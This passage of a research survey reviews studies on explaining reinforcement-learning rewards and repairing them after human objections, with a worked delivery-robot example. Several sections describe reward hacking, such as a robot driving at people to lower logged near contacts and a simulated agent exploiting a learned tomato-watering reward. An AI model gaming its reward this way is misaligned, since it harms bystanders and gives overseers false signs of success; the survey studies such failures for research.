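| HIGHLIGHTS, reward bars | 55 | 31 |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. Reward bars raised accuracy above that level for the driving agent, but no group exceeded it for the Ms. Pac-Man agent. Septon and colleagues suggest that combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars helps when priorities are close. The evidence for this is weak because the 95 per cent intervals for the driving agent overlap widely (34 to 54 per cent for bars with random states, 41 to 69 per cent for bars with HIGHLIGHTS).

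The task also favoured reward bars. In Ms. Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues could not take the correct answers from the weights. An agent with equal weights on every term went mainly for ordinary pills, which give the least reward, because the maze contains so many of them. The researchers therefore determined each agent's priorities from its actions and from the Q-values that the bars display. They acknowledge that reward bars may have suited the task too well.

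Reward bars show what an agent expects to gain but not what it will do. To show the behavior as well, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) introduced a method called COViz in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. A simulator forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it follow its policy for several more steps. A video shows this alternative future together with the real one, so viewers can see the car's two paths separate.

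Two studies tested COViz with three driving agents that had different priorities. In the first, each of 115 participants saw one kind of explanation throughout, while in the second, each of 49 participants saw a different kind for each agent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the agents' priorities and the average satisfaction on a seven-point scale.

| Explanation | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction, study 1 | Satisfaction, study 2 |
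|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 31 | – | 5.4 | – |
| COViz | 42 | 40 | 4.9 | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45 | 48 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64 | 63 | 5.29 | 5.04 |

Combining the two explanations worked significantly better than either alone in both studies. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), a short report on the same method, describes the same three possible answers as the earlier work. With three answers to choose from, people who saw only a summary did no better than guessing. The combination helped most with an agent whose two main priorities were hard to tell apart, because the agent had to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane it preferred.

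This improvement may be only partly due to the video. In the published examples, the reward bars cover only the chosen action when shown alone, but cover both the chosen and rejected actions when shown with the video. Participants in the combined group could therefore compare two sets of term values, as in an RDX. Testing a group with both sets of bars and no video would have shown how much this comparison contributed.

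### Accuracy and satisfaction

People did not prefer the explanations that helped them most. In the first COViz study, the group with the least accurate answers was the most satisfied on average, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second study, 57 per cent of participants ranked the video alone first, and 53 per cent ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination "too confusing for me". Choosing the most popular explanation would therefore mean choosing one with 40 per cent correct answers over one with 63 per cent.

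Participants' confidence did not reflect their accuracy either. It averaged between 3.8 and 4.04 on a five-point scale for all three kinds of explanation in both studies, with no significant differences. Septon and colleagues also found that reward bars improved accuracy but not satisfaction or confidence. Similarly, in the Crafter study, Experiential Explanations led to much better predictions but did not significantly increase overall satisfaction.

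One reason may be that people like explanations that agree with what they already think. In pilot sessions for *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) noticed that participants often rated practice tests as more informative when the tests confirmed their beliefs. A test that corrects a mistake can be more useful but feel less helpful. Satisfaction still matters, since people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but measuring it is a poor substitute for testing what they understood.

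### When more information does not help

In the tank study, people who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only saliency maps, by about 0.54 standard deviations. Seeing both explanations also increased time pressure by more than their separate effects combined. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions. The group that saw both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

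This group predicted worst at three decisions where the group without explanations predicted best. Some of its members tried to consider everything on the screen. The group had access to up to four times as many saliency maps as the group that saw only saliency maps, so the problem may have been the amount of information rather than the combination. At four other decisions, at least 75 per cent of people without an explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation could improve little on that. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for explanations when they need them.

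Sanneman and Shah warn that a complete list of reward weights may contain more than a person can consider at once, and that people who understand every weight may still be unable to work out the best plan. They predicted that explanations using features and weights would work better in simple tasks, and demonstrations of behaviour in complex ones. Narayan reports that earlier researchers found direct lists of rewards and costs overwhelming for complex policies, and used demonstrations instead.

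In Narayan's study, 39 people learned how two simulated robots behave by watching them and taking practice tests. One group only predicted the robot's path, a second also explained its predictions, and a third explained and corrected a wrong path. The extra work made no significant difference to accuracy or reported effort. Thirty people returned one or two days later for a second test. On average, the two groups with extra work had improved slightly and the prediction-only group had got worse, but with only 8 to 12 people per group, the difference was well within the range of chance (p = 0.59 for the number of correct answers). Narayan presents it as evidence of better retention.

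The choice of robot mattered more. On the first test, participants predicted a taxi robot's behavior significantly better than that of a robot that could use a skateboard. The second robot's costs and rewards were more closely balanced. Participants who compared driving agents also had difficulty with close trade-offs. A small change in weight is most likely to change the agent's decision in these cases, so people may have the most trouble understanding an explanation when their objection could have the most effect.

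### Why these results do not test faithfulness

None of these outcomes shows that an explanation is faithful, because participants respond only to the behaviour and the explanation they see. Suppose a developer trained a second network to copy the tank agent's choices exactly, without calculating term values, and displayed the original reward bars beside it. Participants would make the same predictions, write the same descriptions and give the same ratings, but the values in the bars would play no part in the second network's choices.

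The tank agent was designed to choose its target by adding up the values in the bars, so the bars were faithful about that final step. Septon et al. and Amitai et al. built their agents on HRA, so their bars were faithful in the same sense but could be wrong about how much reward an action would bring. A participant who read those bars correctly could identify the agent's priorities and still predict the wrong reward.

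In the tank study, one participant in the group without explanations correctly predicted a target, reasoning that it had the lowest health of all the enemies. This reasoning is doubtful because, according to the agent's designers, the agent should prefer large, healthy targets. The same participant later cited low health as a reason for the agent to attack an enemy tank, which the agent normally ignored.

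Scores for written descriptions have the same limitation. The researchers marked the descriptions against the four ideas that the designers wanted the agent to follow, so a high score means that a description matches the intended design.

### What a person needs to know before objecting

The delivery robot's maker can use a person's objection to the robot's choice only if it's clear what the person wants changed. To make that clear, the person has to understand the units, the weights and the alternative action. For example, a bar of −3 points for near contacts could mean 0.3 near contacts at 10 points each or 3 near contacts at 1 point each. Someone who wants a higher penalty might be satisfied with the 10-point robot but not the 1-point robot, although their bars are identical.

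The alternative matters because every route has drawbacks. Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study saw bars only for the action the agent chose, so they could judge the agent's priorities but not what it had given up. Someone who says of the delivery robot, "It shouldn't use the corridor," may not know that the ramp takes 4 minutes longer and uses 6 more watt-hours. If they do know and still think that avoiding a quarter of a near contact is worth the extra time and energy, they are asking for a penalty above 18.4 points per near contact, which the robot's maker can act on.

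Three questions would test this knowledge directly:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How many near contacts should the robot have in 100 trips through the corridor? | About 30 |
| How many minutes of lateness cost as much as one near contact? | Ten |
| What would change if the robot took the ramp? | 4 more minutes, 6 more watt-hours and 0.25 fewer near contacts per trip |

The experiments with reward bars and COViz did not include questions like these. Sanneman and Shah's test of relative weights comes closest, but it does not cover units or the consequences of the rejected action. The participants in these experiments also judged simulated agents that had no effect on their lives, whereas a person who walks through the corridor every day has more reason to study the explanation.

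## How objections to an explanation change the reward

Someone who has read why the delivery robot took the corridor may object that it should have taken the ramp. The robot's maker needs to know what went wrong before acting on this objection. The reward may penalise near contacts too lightly, or it may leave out something the person cares about. If the reward is fine, the fault may lie in a poor forecast or in a policy that does not follow the reward, and changing the reward will not fix either problem.

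### Finding the fault

| Fault | What the person might say | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | "Four minutes aren't worth that risk to people." | Change the weight |
| Missing metric | "It stops in the doorway and I can't get my wheelchair past." | Add a reward term |
| Badly learned value | "There are far more people in there than it expects." | Gather more experience and relearn the value |
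| Policy that does not follow the reward | "It uses the corridor even when the door is slow." | Change the training conditions and retrain |

The maker should check the forecasts before discussing anyone's priorities. If the ramp scores higher with the measured minutes, watt-hours and near contacts, the present weights already favor the route the person wanted, and faithfulness tests can help find out why the robot took the corridor. If the corridor does score higher, a person who knows the ramp's figures and still prefers it is disputing a weight, unless their reason is something the figures don't measure.

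Suppose the corridor really averages 0.6 near contacts, and the critic's forecast of 0.3 is wrong. The ramp then avoids 0.55 near contacts, worth 5.5 points, which is more than the 4.6 points the corridor saves in time and energy, so the ramp was already the better route under the old weights. If the maker mistakes the complaint for a dispute about weights and raises the penalty from 10 to 19 points per near contact, the robot will leave the corridor too readily once it has learned the right figure. It will take the ramp whenever doing so avoids more than 0.24 near contacts, whereas under the old weights, which nobody had disputed, the limit was 0.46.

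The wheelchair user's complaint shows why a missing metric needs its own term. None of the robot's three terms counts blocked doorways. A higher penalty for near contacts could make the problem worse, because the robot might stop more often to let people pass.

### When the explanation is unfaithful

Suppose now that the robot follows the blue floor, but its maker explains that the time saved outweighed the near contacts. Anyone who believes this will ask for a higher penalty for near contacts. The maker raises it to 19 points and retrains the robot, which still takes the corridor because the training simulator still paints the better route blue, so 19 points seems too few. After several more rounds, the penalty may have reached 40 points without changing the robot's route.

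The damage appears when someone finds the real fault and varies the floor colour in training to fix it. The robot then follows its reward, which now penalises one near contact as much as 40 minutes of lateness. It takes the ramp whenever doing so avoids more than about one near contact in nine trips, although nobody asked for that trade-off.

The RDX of the Lunar Lander agent that crashed could have similarly misled its developers into adjusting weights when the problem was how HRA had learned the values.

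### From objections to limits on a weight

If the forecasts are right and the robot follows its reward, an objection to a route becomes an inequality. Let $p_L$, $p_E$ and $p_N$ be the penalties per minute, per watt-hour and per near contact. The ramp scores higher than the corridor if

$$4p_L + 6p_E < 0.25\,p_N$$

At the current penalties for lateness and energy, the left side is 4.6, so meeting the objection takes more than 18.4 points, the value at which the choice changes.

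A colleague then complains that the robot should keep to the corridor in the evening. Lateness and energy are the same as at midday, but the corridor averages 0.26 near contacts and the ramp 0.02. This objection requires

$$4p_L + 6p_E > 0.24\,p_N$$

which means a penalty of less than about 19.17 points. A penalty of 19 satisfies both people. The ramp then leads by 0.15 points at midday, and the corridor leads by 0.04 in the evening.

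Such small leads depend on very precise measurements. If the true difference at midday were 0.24 near contacts instead of 0.25, the lower limit would also be 19.17, and no penalty would work. Even after 3,500 trips by each route, the standard error would be as large as that 0.01 gap. The calculation is good evidence that the two demands are compatible in principle, but the maker should not rely on the figure of 19.

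Other changes would satisfy both people too. The maker could leave near contacts at 10 points and cut the penalty for lateness to 0.46 per minute, which puts the left side at 2.44, between the 2.4 and 2.5 that the two objections allow. A robot with this reward would use only 4.6 watt-hours to save a minute, while the robot with the 19-point penalty would use 10. Neither person has said anything about energy, so the maker needs to ask them before choosing.

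Sometimes no weights satisfy everyone. If the ramp averaged only 0.005 near contacts in the evening, the evening limit would fall to about 18.04 points, below the 18.4 that the midday objection requires. Changing the other two penalties would not help, because the left side cannot be both less than $0.25\,p_N$ and more than $0.255\,p_N$. The two people may disagree, in which case somebody has to decide between them. Or they may both be reacting to something the metrics leave out. For example, the midday crowd may include many people on crutches, for whom a near contact is more dangerous. The maker cannot tell from the arithmetic which is true, but can ask them.

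### Why retraining can break the solution

Like the flip calculation, these limits hold only if the robot keeps its present policy. Suppose it can slow down near people in the corridor, which adds 1.5 minutes and prevents 0.1 near contacts on average. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the penalty for a near contact is more than 15 points, so the robot never does it at the present penalty. The table shows what happens at higher penalties.

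| | Corridor, full speed | Corridor, slowing down | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midday, penalty 19 | −8.70 | −8.30 | −8.55 |
| Evening, penalty 19 | −7.94 | −7.54 | −7.98 |
| Midday, penalty 21 | −9.30 | −8.70 | −8.65 |
| Evening, penalty 21 | −8.46 | −7.86 | −8.02 |

With a penalty of 19 points, the retrained robot still takes the corridor at midday, but more slowly. With the new metrics, the two objections require a penalty between about 20.7 and 22.1 points, and 21 satisfies both. The maker therefore has to retrain the robot, measure again and recalculate the limits, perhaps several times. The maker should also ask the first person again, since someone who objected to a robot rushing through a crowd may not mind one that slows down.

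Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that new reward weights can have widespread effects. They used PPO to train an agent that redesigns the area around a metro station by assigning a use and a building density to each plot. Its reward combines density, variety of land use, expected metro use and feasibility, which is higher when a plan needs less demolition and construction. For Xintiandi station in Shanghai, they moved most of the weight on density to housing and retrained the agent.

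| Reward term | Old weight | New weight | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential density | 0.0825 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Business density | 0.1675 | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.089 |
| Office density | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.340 | 0.766 |
| Variety of land use | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.839 | 0.808 |
| Metro use | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.227 | 0.265 |
| Feasibility | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.451 | 0.371 |

Residential density tripled, as intended. But business density also rose, although its weight had fallen by almost three-quarters, and feasibility dropped with its weight unchanged. A calculation from the old plan's metrics would not have predicted any of these changes.

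The new weights may not have caused all of these shifts. Multiplying each plan's results by the new weights gives 0.24 for the new plan and 0.36 for the old one, so training missed a better plan that the agent had already found under the old weights. A person who disliked the new plan might blame the weights when the problem was a policy that scored poorly under them.

Raising the weight on feasibility from 0.2 to 0.8 improved feasibility. Yang and colleagues write that the plan also kept more of the existing buildings, but the demolition ratio they report rose from 0.34 to 0.47. If that ratio is right, a resident who had asked for the higher weight to save buildings would have got more demolition. This could happen because the feasibility term combines demolition with new construction, and the new plan included far less construction. Separate terms for demolition and construction would let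 people object to one without affecting the other.

### REVEALE: judging explanations instead of actions

The people in the robot example objected to routes. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed asking people to judge the explanations instead. Their framework, REVEALE, is meant for rewards that a program has inferred from examples. The program is given pairs of recorded runs, with the better run in each pair marked, and looks for a reward that fits these rankings.

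Many rewards can fit the same rankings. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which the driver always stops for people crossing with dogs. The car should learn to stop for people or dogs, but the recordings fit equally well with stopping only for people with dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. A car that has learned to stop only for people with dogs may not stop for a dog on its own. More recordings from the same streets would not reveal this mistake if dogs there are never alone.

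REVEALE gives each candidate reward $R$ a probability, which depends at first on how well $R$ fits the rankings $D$:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_i \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i^1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i^1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_i^2)}}$$

Here $\tau_i^1$ is the better run in pair $i$, $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a run, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the method gives the rankings. A tester then picks a state from the recordings and asks for an explanation of the reward there. The program gives the value of the most probable reward in that state and a score for each feature's influence. For the car, the tester might ask about a person walking a dog and find that the dog has hardly any influence by itself. The tester thus learns from a familiar scene how the car would respond to one it has never encountered, such as a dog without a person.

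The tester approves or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the tester can write down the correct scores or, more realistically, compare the explanation with one from another candidate reward and say which is closer to the right reasoning. With $C$ for all the feedback so far, the new probabilities are

$$P(R \mid D, C) \propto P(C \mid R)\,P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

where $P(C \mid R)$ is zero if the explanations of $R$ conflict with the feedback and a constant otherwise. A comparison therefore rules out every reward whose explanation is closer to the one the tester liked less. The cycle repeats until the most probable reward passes all the tests. These probabilities take too much computation when the reward is a neural network, so Mahmud and colleagues instead train the network to fit the rankings and the feedback together.

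The tests used five simulated tasks with misleading training data. In the first three, the reward was a weighted sum of features, and the method received 64 comparisons of explanations. In the other two, the reward was a neural network, and the method received 256 comparisons. The table shows the average reward that agents earned in new situations, over 60 repetitions. Signed explanations show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, while unsigned ones (saliency maps) show only how strongly it affects the reward.

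| Task | Problem in the training data | No feedback | Signed explanations | Unsigned explanations | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Water is always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Dogs are always with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | There is no lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | Roads with a good phone signal have more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
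| CoinRush | Coins and enemies have fixed colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

With signed explanations, the agents did almost as well as with the true reward in four tasks, and in AVNav they closed about two-thirds of the gap. Recording more runs could not replace the feedback, because accuracy without it stopped improving after 128 runs for the weighted sums and 1,024 for the neural networks.

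In DogWalk, feedback on unsigned explanations was much worse than no feedback. These explanations correctly showed that dogs mattered, but they left out the direction of the effect, so they didn't show whether the car should stop for dogs. The tester's judgements could therefore all be right and still lead to the wrong reward.

### What REVEALE's guarantee assumes

Mahmud and colleagues prove that the method ends with a reward that fits all the rankings and passes all the tests, though it may not be the reward people intended. For rewards that are weighted sums, they also prove that one correct signed explanation from the tester identifies the intended reward completely. However, the signed explanation of a weighted sum is its list of weights, so a tester who can write the correct explanation could have written the reward directly. One correct unsigned explanation can leave up to $2^d$ possible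 rewards for $d$ features, or eight for the delivery robot's three metrics.

Comparisons require less of the tester. If the pairs of explanations are random, each comparison is expected to halve the range of possible rewards, so seven would remove 99 per cent of it. Mahmud and colleagues note that real explanations may not be random. In their tests, accuracy on weighted sums peaked at 64 comparisons.

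The theory also assumes that the available features can express the intended reward, that every judgement is correct, and that the tester and the program measure the similarity of explanations in the same way. For weighted sums, a single mistake can give the intended reward a probability of zero, which no later feedback can raise. Approval is especially risky because REVEALE treats an approved explanation as exactly right, so a tester who approves one that looks roughly right rules out the intended weights. The study reports no human testers, so it does not show how often people would make such mistakes.

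REVEALE explains the learned reward but not how an agent trained on that reward chooses its actions. If the delivery robot had learned a reward that gave points for blue floors, a tester could find and correct this. But if the reward were right and only the policy followed blue floors, the robot would pass every test, as would the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues.

### Learning about a reward from pairs of runs

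Besides feature scores, a learned reward can be explained by comparing examples of behaviour. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) show two short stretches of behaviour that begin in the same state, with the average reward for each. In their example, a car earns +4 for driving straight ahead and +2 for swerving. A viewer might conclude that the reward penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane, and can then decide whether it should.

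A search algorithm looks for pairs of stretches that score well on six criteria, which include earning clearly different rewards, resembling each other in other ways and being short. The researchers applied the method to a reward that a program had inferred from 1,000 demonstrations in a grid world where the agent rescues people from a burning building.

Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of a human viewer, so no person judged an explanation, an outcome or a weight in the study. The network was trained on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features, and then predicted the rewards of new stretches. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so it learned part of the reward but missed a good deal. It learned much more from the search algorithm's pairs than from random ones. A person would not sit through 800 examples, and might need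 different ones. Short stretches gave the network little or no advantage, but Wehner and colleagues expect them to matter more to people, who can draw conclusions about only a few features at once. They suggest that users who notice a fault could correct the reward with new demonstrations, but they did not test this.

### A panel that sets the weights

A panel of 19 students, researchers and practitioners, most with at least six years' experience, took part in the land-use study. They chose the weights for density, variety, metro use and feasibility at two stations, but did not judge explanations. For Xintiandi, a historic central district, they gave feasibility the most weight (0.28) and metro use the least (0.22). They gave density 0.23, whereas the study team's own weights had put half of the total on it. The team retrained the agent with the panel's weights and showed the panel the resulting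 plan for Xintiandi.

About 63 per cent of the panel named density as a strength of the plan, and the same share named its design. Some wrote that the plan ignored the district's history and could have been for any station. Others worried that the tall offices would leave pedestrians with too little shade and too much heat. These objections point to missing metrics, since none of the four terms measures shade or local character. Yang and colleagues say that such comments can lead to new weights or constraints and then to another plan, but the panel reviewed only one plan.

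The plan was also a poor test of the panel's weights. The earlier plan for Xintiandi, which used the researchers' own weights, had more variety, higher metro use and nearly the same feasibility. Under the panel's weights, these three terms add up to 0.40 for the earlier plan and 0.38 for the new one, and the earlier plan also has a much higher reported density. The panel therefore commented on a plan that met the panel's priorities less well than one the researchers already had. Some of the objections may have been to the results of poor training, but without an explanation the panel couldn't tell.

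### Asking about outcomes before they happen

Setting weights directly is difficult because their meaning depends on the units. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, infer them from choices between imagined outcomes. Their method, EARS, begins with a structured conversation about what the reward should measure. A facilitator and a stakeholder discuss which aims people may have and which of these can be measured with the available data. This produces a short list of metrics, with the likely range of each metric and a program for calculating it. For pandemic rules, the metrics might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity.

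EARS then makes up outcomes by picking values from these ranges, and asks which of two outcomes is better. The two differ in at most two metrics, so that they are easier to compare. If $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are the totals of the metrics in two outcomes and someone prefers $\Phi_1$, the weights $w$ must satisfy

$$w \cdot (\Phi_1 - \Phi_2) \geq \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small margin. The delivery robot's two objections have the same form. EARS also looks for the most useful next question, which is the pair of outcomes on which the remaining possible weights disagree most. For the robot, the penalty has to lie between 18.4 and 19.17 points, so the maker could ask whether avoiding four near contacts is worth 75 minutes of lateness in total. Either answer would cut the range roughly in half, because 75 divided by 4 is 18.75. The maker could ask this without sending the robot anywhere.

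Language models played both the stakeholder and the facilitator in the experiments. The researchers then used either a known reward or another language model to choose between the outcomes. They scored how closely the learned reward's ranking of simulated runs matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. In an insulin task that put health risks first, EARS scored 0.85 when a language model chose between outcomes using a realistic written description of the aims. A language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description scored 0.27. In one of the traffic tasks, EARS scored close to zero, which was worse than writing the reward directly.

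When the choices were generated from the known reward, the researchers used 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons, far more than most people would agree to make. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people can reason sensibly about outcomes that may be physically impossible. No people judged explanations, outcomes or weights here. Language models judged outcomes in their place.

### Feedback in words

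The manager of a public health programme may know only that older patients should get somewhat more attention during the flu season. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) turns such a wish into a new reward term. A language model reads the wish and assigns a small bonus or penalty to each group of patients. A program adds these to the existing reward, and the usual planning software finds the best plan for the combined reward. The program then measures how the results have changed since the last round and adds a short description of the change to the language model's next prompt, and the cycle repeats. Xiong and Tambe call the new term a shaping reward, but unlike potential-based shaping, it is meant to change which plan is best.

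In the simulation, a programme could call 400 of 800 mothers in each round. Under the original reward, 22 per cent of the calls went to mothers with low incomes. After a request to favour this group, their share rose to 75 per cent, although the researchers described the request as being for only a slight preference. A request to favour older mothers raised their share from 47.6 to 53.3 per cent and reduced the value of the original objective by less than 1 per cent.

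The automatic feedback was not always sensible. When older mothers were already at 53.3 per cent, the program reported that the 50 per cent target had been met, then recommended a larger bonus to reach it. Xiong and Tambe prove that the method converges to a plan in the Pareto set for the two aims, but they assume that the written feedback points in roughly the right direction on average, and this assumption is the part most in doubt. No people took part in the experiments. The program judged outcomes, and nobody saw an explanation of why a particular mother did or did not get a call.

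### Tracing a bad answer to its training data

A chatbot's reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It has no named weights to adjust, so Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, look for the choices that led to a bad answer. They describe each answer by the numbers in the reward model's last layer before the output. They then search for a small set of training pairs whose differences combine to match the bad answer, so that

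$$r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \sum_i \omega_i \left(r(x_i,y_i^w) - r(x_i,y_i^l)\right)$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the bad answer to the prompt $\bar{x}$, $y_i^w$ and $y_i^l$ are the preferred and rejected answers in training pair $i$, and the shares $\omega_i$ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If no exact match exists, the method uses the closest one. The explanation is a list of earlier human choices that together account for the bad answer's reward.

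To repair the chatbot, the researchers partly reverse the reward model's training on these pairs. They then use the new reward model to retrain the chatbot on the prompts that had received bad answers, while keeping its behaviour on other prompts close to what it was. They prefer this to deleting the pairs and starting again, which would take more computation and could worsen answers that the same pairs had improved.

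The method needs a few hundred labelled answers. In the dialogue tests, another reward model scored the answers to 500 prompts, and the researchers used human evaluations to set the score below which an answer counted as bad. People helped to judge the answers, but they did not judge the explanations. GPT-4 compared the answers of one small PPO-trained chatbot with those of its version from before reinforcement learning. It preferred the trained chatbot's answers in 68.0 per cent of cases before the repair and 78.5 per cent after it.

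Liu and colleagues also take the improvement as evidence that the explanations are correct. On the prompts with bad answers, the repaired chatbots beat the unrepaired ones in about 69 to 81 per cent of comparisons. But further training aimed at these prompts might have helped even if the method had picked the wrong pairs. A fairer test would compare this repair with one that reverses the training on an equal number of randomly chosen pairs, much as He and colleagues compared their repair with general training data.

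## Checking whether the revised agent is better

Changing a weight and retraining the delivery robot produces a new policy, but it may behave exactly like the old one or perform worse. The people who objected may not notice, because they see only a few of the robot's trips.

### Why a revision can fail

Some changes to the reward are too small to affect what the agent does. For example, the robot's midday choice flips when the penalty for near contacts reaches 18.4 points, so if the penalty were raised from 10 to 13, a perfectly trained robot would make the same trip as before.

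A larger increase in the near-contact penalty can reward bad behaviour. Suppose the robot can drive straight at people and stop just outside the distance that counts as a near contact, so that they step aside. The stopping adds 3 minutes to the corridor trip but prevents 0.2 near contacts. At 10 points per near contact, this isn't worth the time. At 19 points, the trip scores −5 − 1 − 1.9 = −7.9, which beats the ramp's −8.55. Logged near contacts would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 per trip, even though the robot was treating people in the corridor worse.

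Rewards learned from feedback can have similar loopholes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a simulated agent that had to water tomatoes. A standard method learned a reward from 1,800 comparisons, many of which favoured the run that visited more tomatoes. The learned reward gave points for every step onto a tomato square instead of only the first, so the agent stayed on one square.

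Random variation between training runs can also hide an improvement or make one appear where there is none. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared methods for learning a reward, they ran each one with nine random seeds and averaged the middle five results, because in several settings a few runs were extreme or the results fell into two separate groups. The length of training matters too. One of their repaired rewards, for a simulated insulin pump, worked well with new seeds, but the agent performed worse when they trained it for much longer than they had during the repair.

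### Objections based on a mistaken picture

Sometimes the person who objects is wrong about the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, define a misspecified reward in terms of what a person expects the agent to do. Each expectation limits how often the agent should be in a set of states $S_e$, for example

$$\sum_{s \in S_e} x^\pi(s) \leq k$$

where $x^\pi(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which policy $\pi$ visits state $s$. Setting $k$ to zero forbids the states altogether. A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the agent might adopt would meet all the expectations in the environment as the person imagines it. Such a reward is misspecified if, in the agent's actual environment, at least one optimal policy fails at least one expectation.

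Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example in which an agent can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up which switch leads to it, so any reward the supervisor would accept makes the agent press the switch that leads to the unsafe state. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that works in both the environment the supervisor imagines and the real one.

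Suppose, similarly, that a person expects the delivery robot to have at most 0.1 near contacts per trip and deliver within 4 minutes, and believes that the ramp takes 3 minutes instead of 6. In the building they imagine, the ramp meets both expectations and scores −3 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −5.1, ahead of the corridor's −6. The current reward is therefore human-sufficient. It is also misspecified, because the real robot takes the corridor and has 0.3 near contacts per trip. A higher penalty for near contacts would send it up the ramp, where it would be late. Since neither route meets both expectations, the maker should correct the person's belief before changing the weights. An RDX that lists minutes as well as points would reveal the misunderstanding.

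Mechergui and Sreedharan also propose a method that asks the person about states instead of weights. A program uses the reward and the person's beliefs about the environment to infer which states the person might want the agent to reach or avoid. It then looks for a policy that meets all of these possible expectations in the real environment, and asks about individual states only if it cannot find one. Across 20 combinations of task and grid size, it needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence of what the person really wants, asked no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. No people took part in the test, and the program got its answers from a list of correct ones. It also started with an exact description of the person's mistaken beliefs, which the robot's maker would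 first have to discover.

### Recognising a worse update

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell if their feedback has improved an agent. The agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants learned the scoring in advance: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 per step. After a quiz and three practice games, they completed five rounds of feedback.

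In each round, a participant watched the agent play and, wherever they disagreed with its action, supplied the one they would have preferred. The system then chose the next policy from six that the researchers had already trained with PPO, rather than retraining the agent. Each policy put different weights on the balls, the lava and the steps. From those close to the current policy, the system picked the one that agreed with most of the participant's corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

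The researchers kept data from 280 participants in four groups. One group received only a notice, and the new policy took effect automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the policies on the board where they had given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

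In the group that received only a notice, each update was the best available match for the participant's corrections. Of these updates, 74 per cent improved the score on the feedback board, but only 65 per cent improved the average over 18 boards. The table compares two of the groups that watched both policies.

| | Feedback board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Worse updates: chose the better policy, judged over 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
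| Better updates: chose the better policy, judged on the feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Average rating for "helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" | 5.06 | 4.55 |

People who saw the feedback board again recognised a worse update less than half the time. An update can improve the agent's behaviour on that board and worsen it on most others, so these people were not necessarily careless. The replay was better for judging the agent on that one board, and people found it more helpful for seeing the effect of their feedback. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups that saw a demonstration.

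At the end, participants could play for a cash bonus themselves or let their agent play for them. People who had seen the boards with the largest differences chose the agent most often, but only the random-board group chose it significantly less often. The largest-differences group was also the only one in which people who relied on their agent had significantly better agents than those who did not. This suggests that their trust depended partly on how good the agent was.

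The difference between 42.0 and 72.7 per cent is strong evidence that the choice of demonstration matters. However, the reported statistics for the main comparisons imply that the tests counted each choice separately, even though one person made up to five. The bigger limitation for a disputed reward is that everyone in the study had to use the same scoring, so the researchers could calculate which policy was better and which board showed the largest difference. When people disagree about the weights, the maker can instead look for the trips on which minutes, watt-hours or near contacts changed most. Nobody in the study saw reward terms, so the study does not show whether an RDX for each policy would have helped.

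### Repairing a reward by comparing behaviour

Comparisons of behaviour can also produce the revision itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a proxy reward, a designer's imperfect attempt to write down the real aim, and learn a correction $g$ for each step:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

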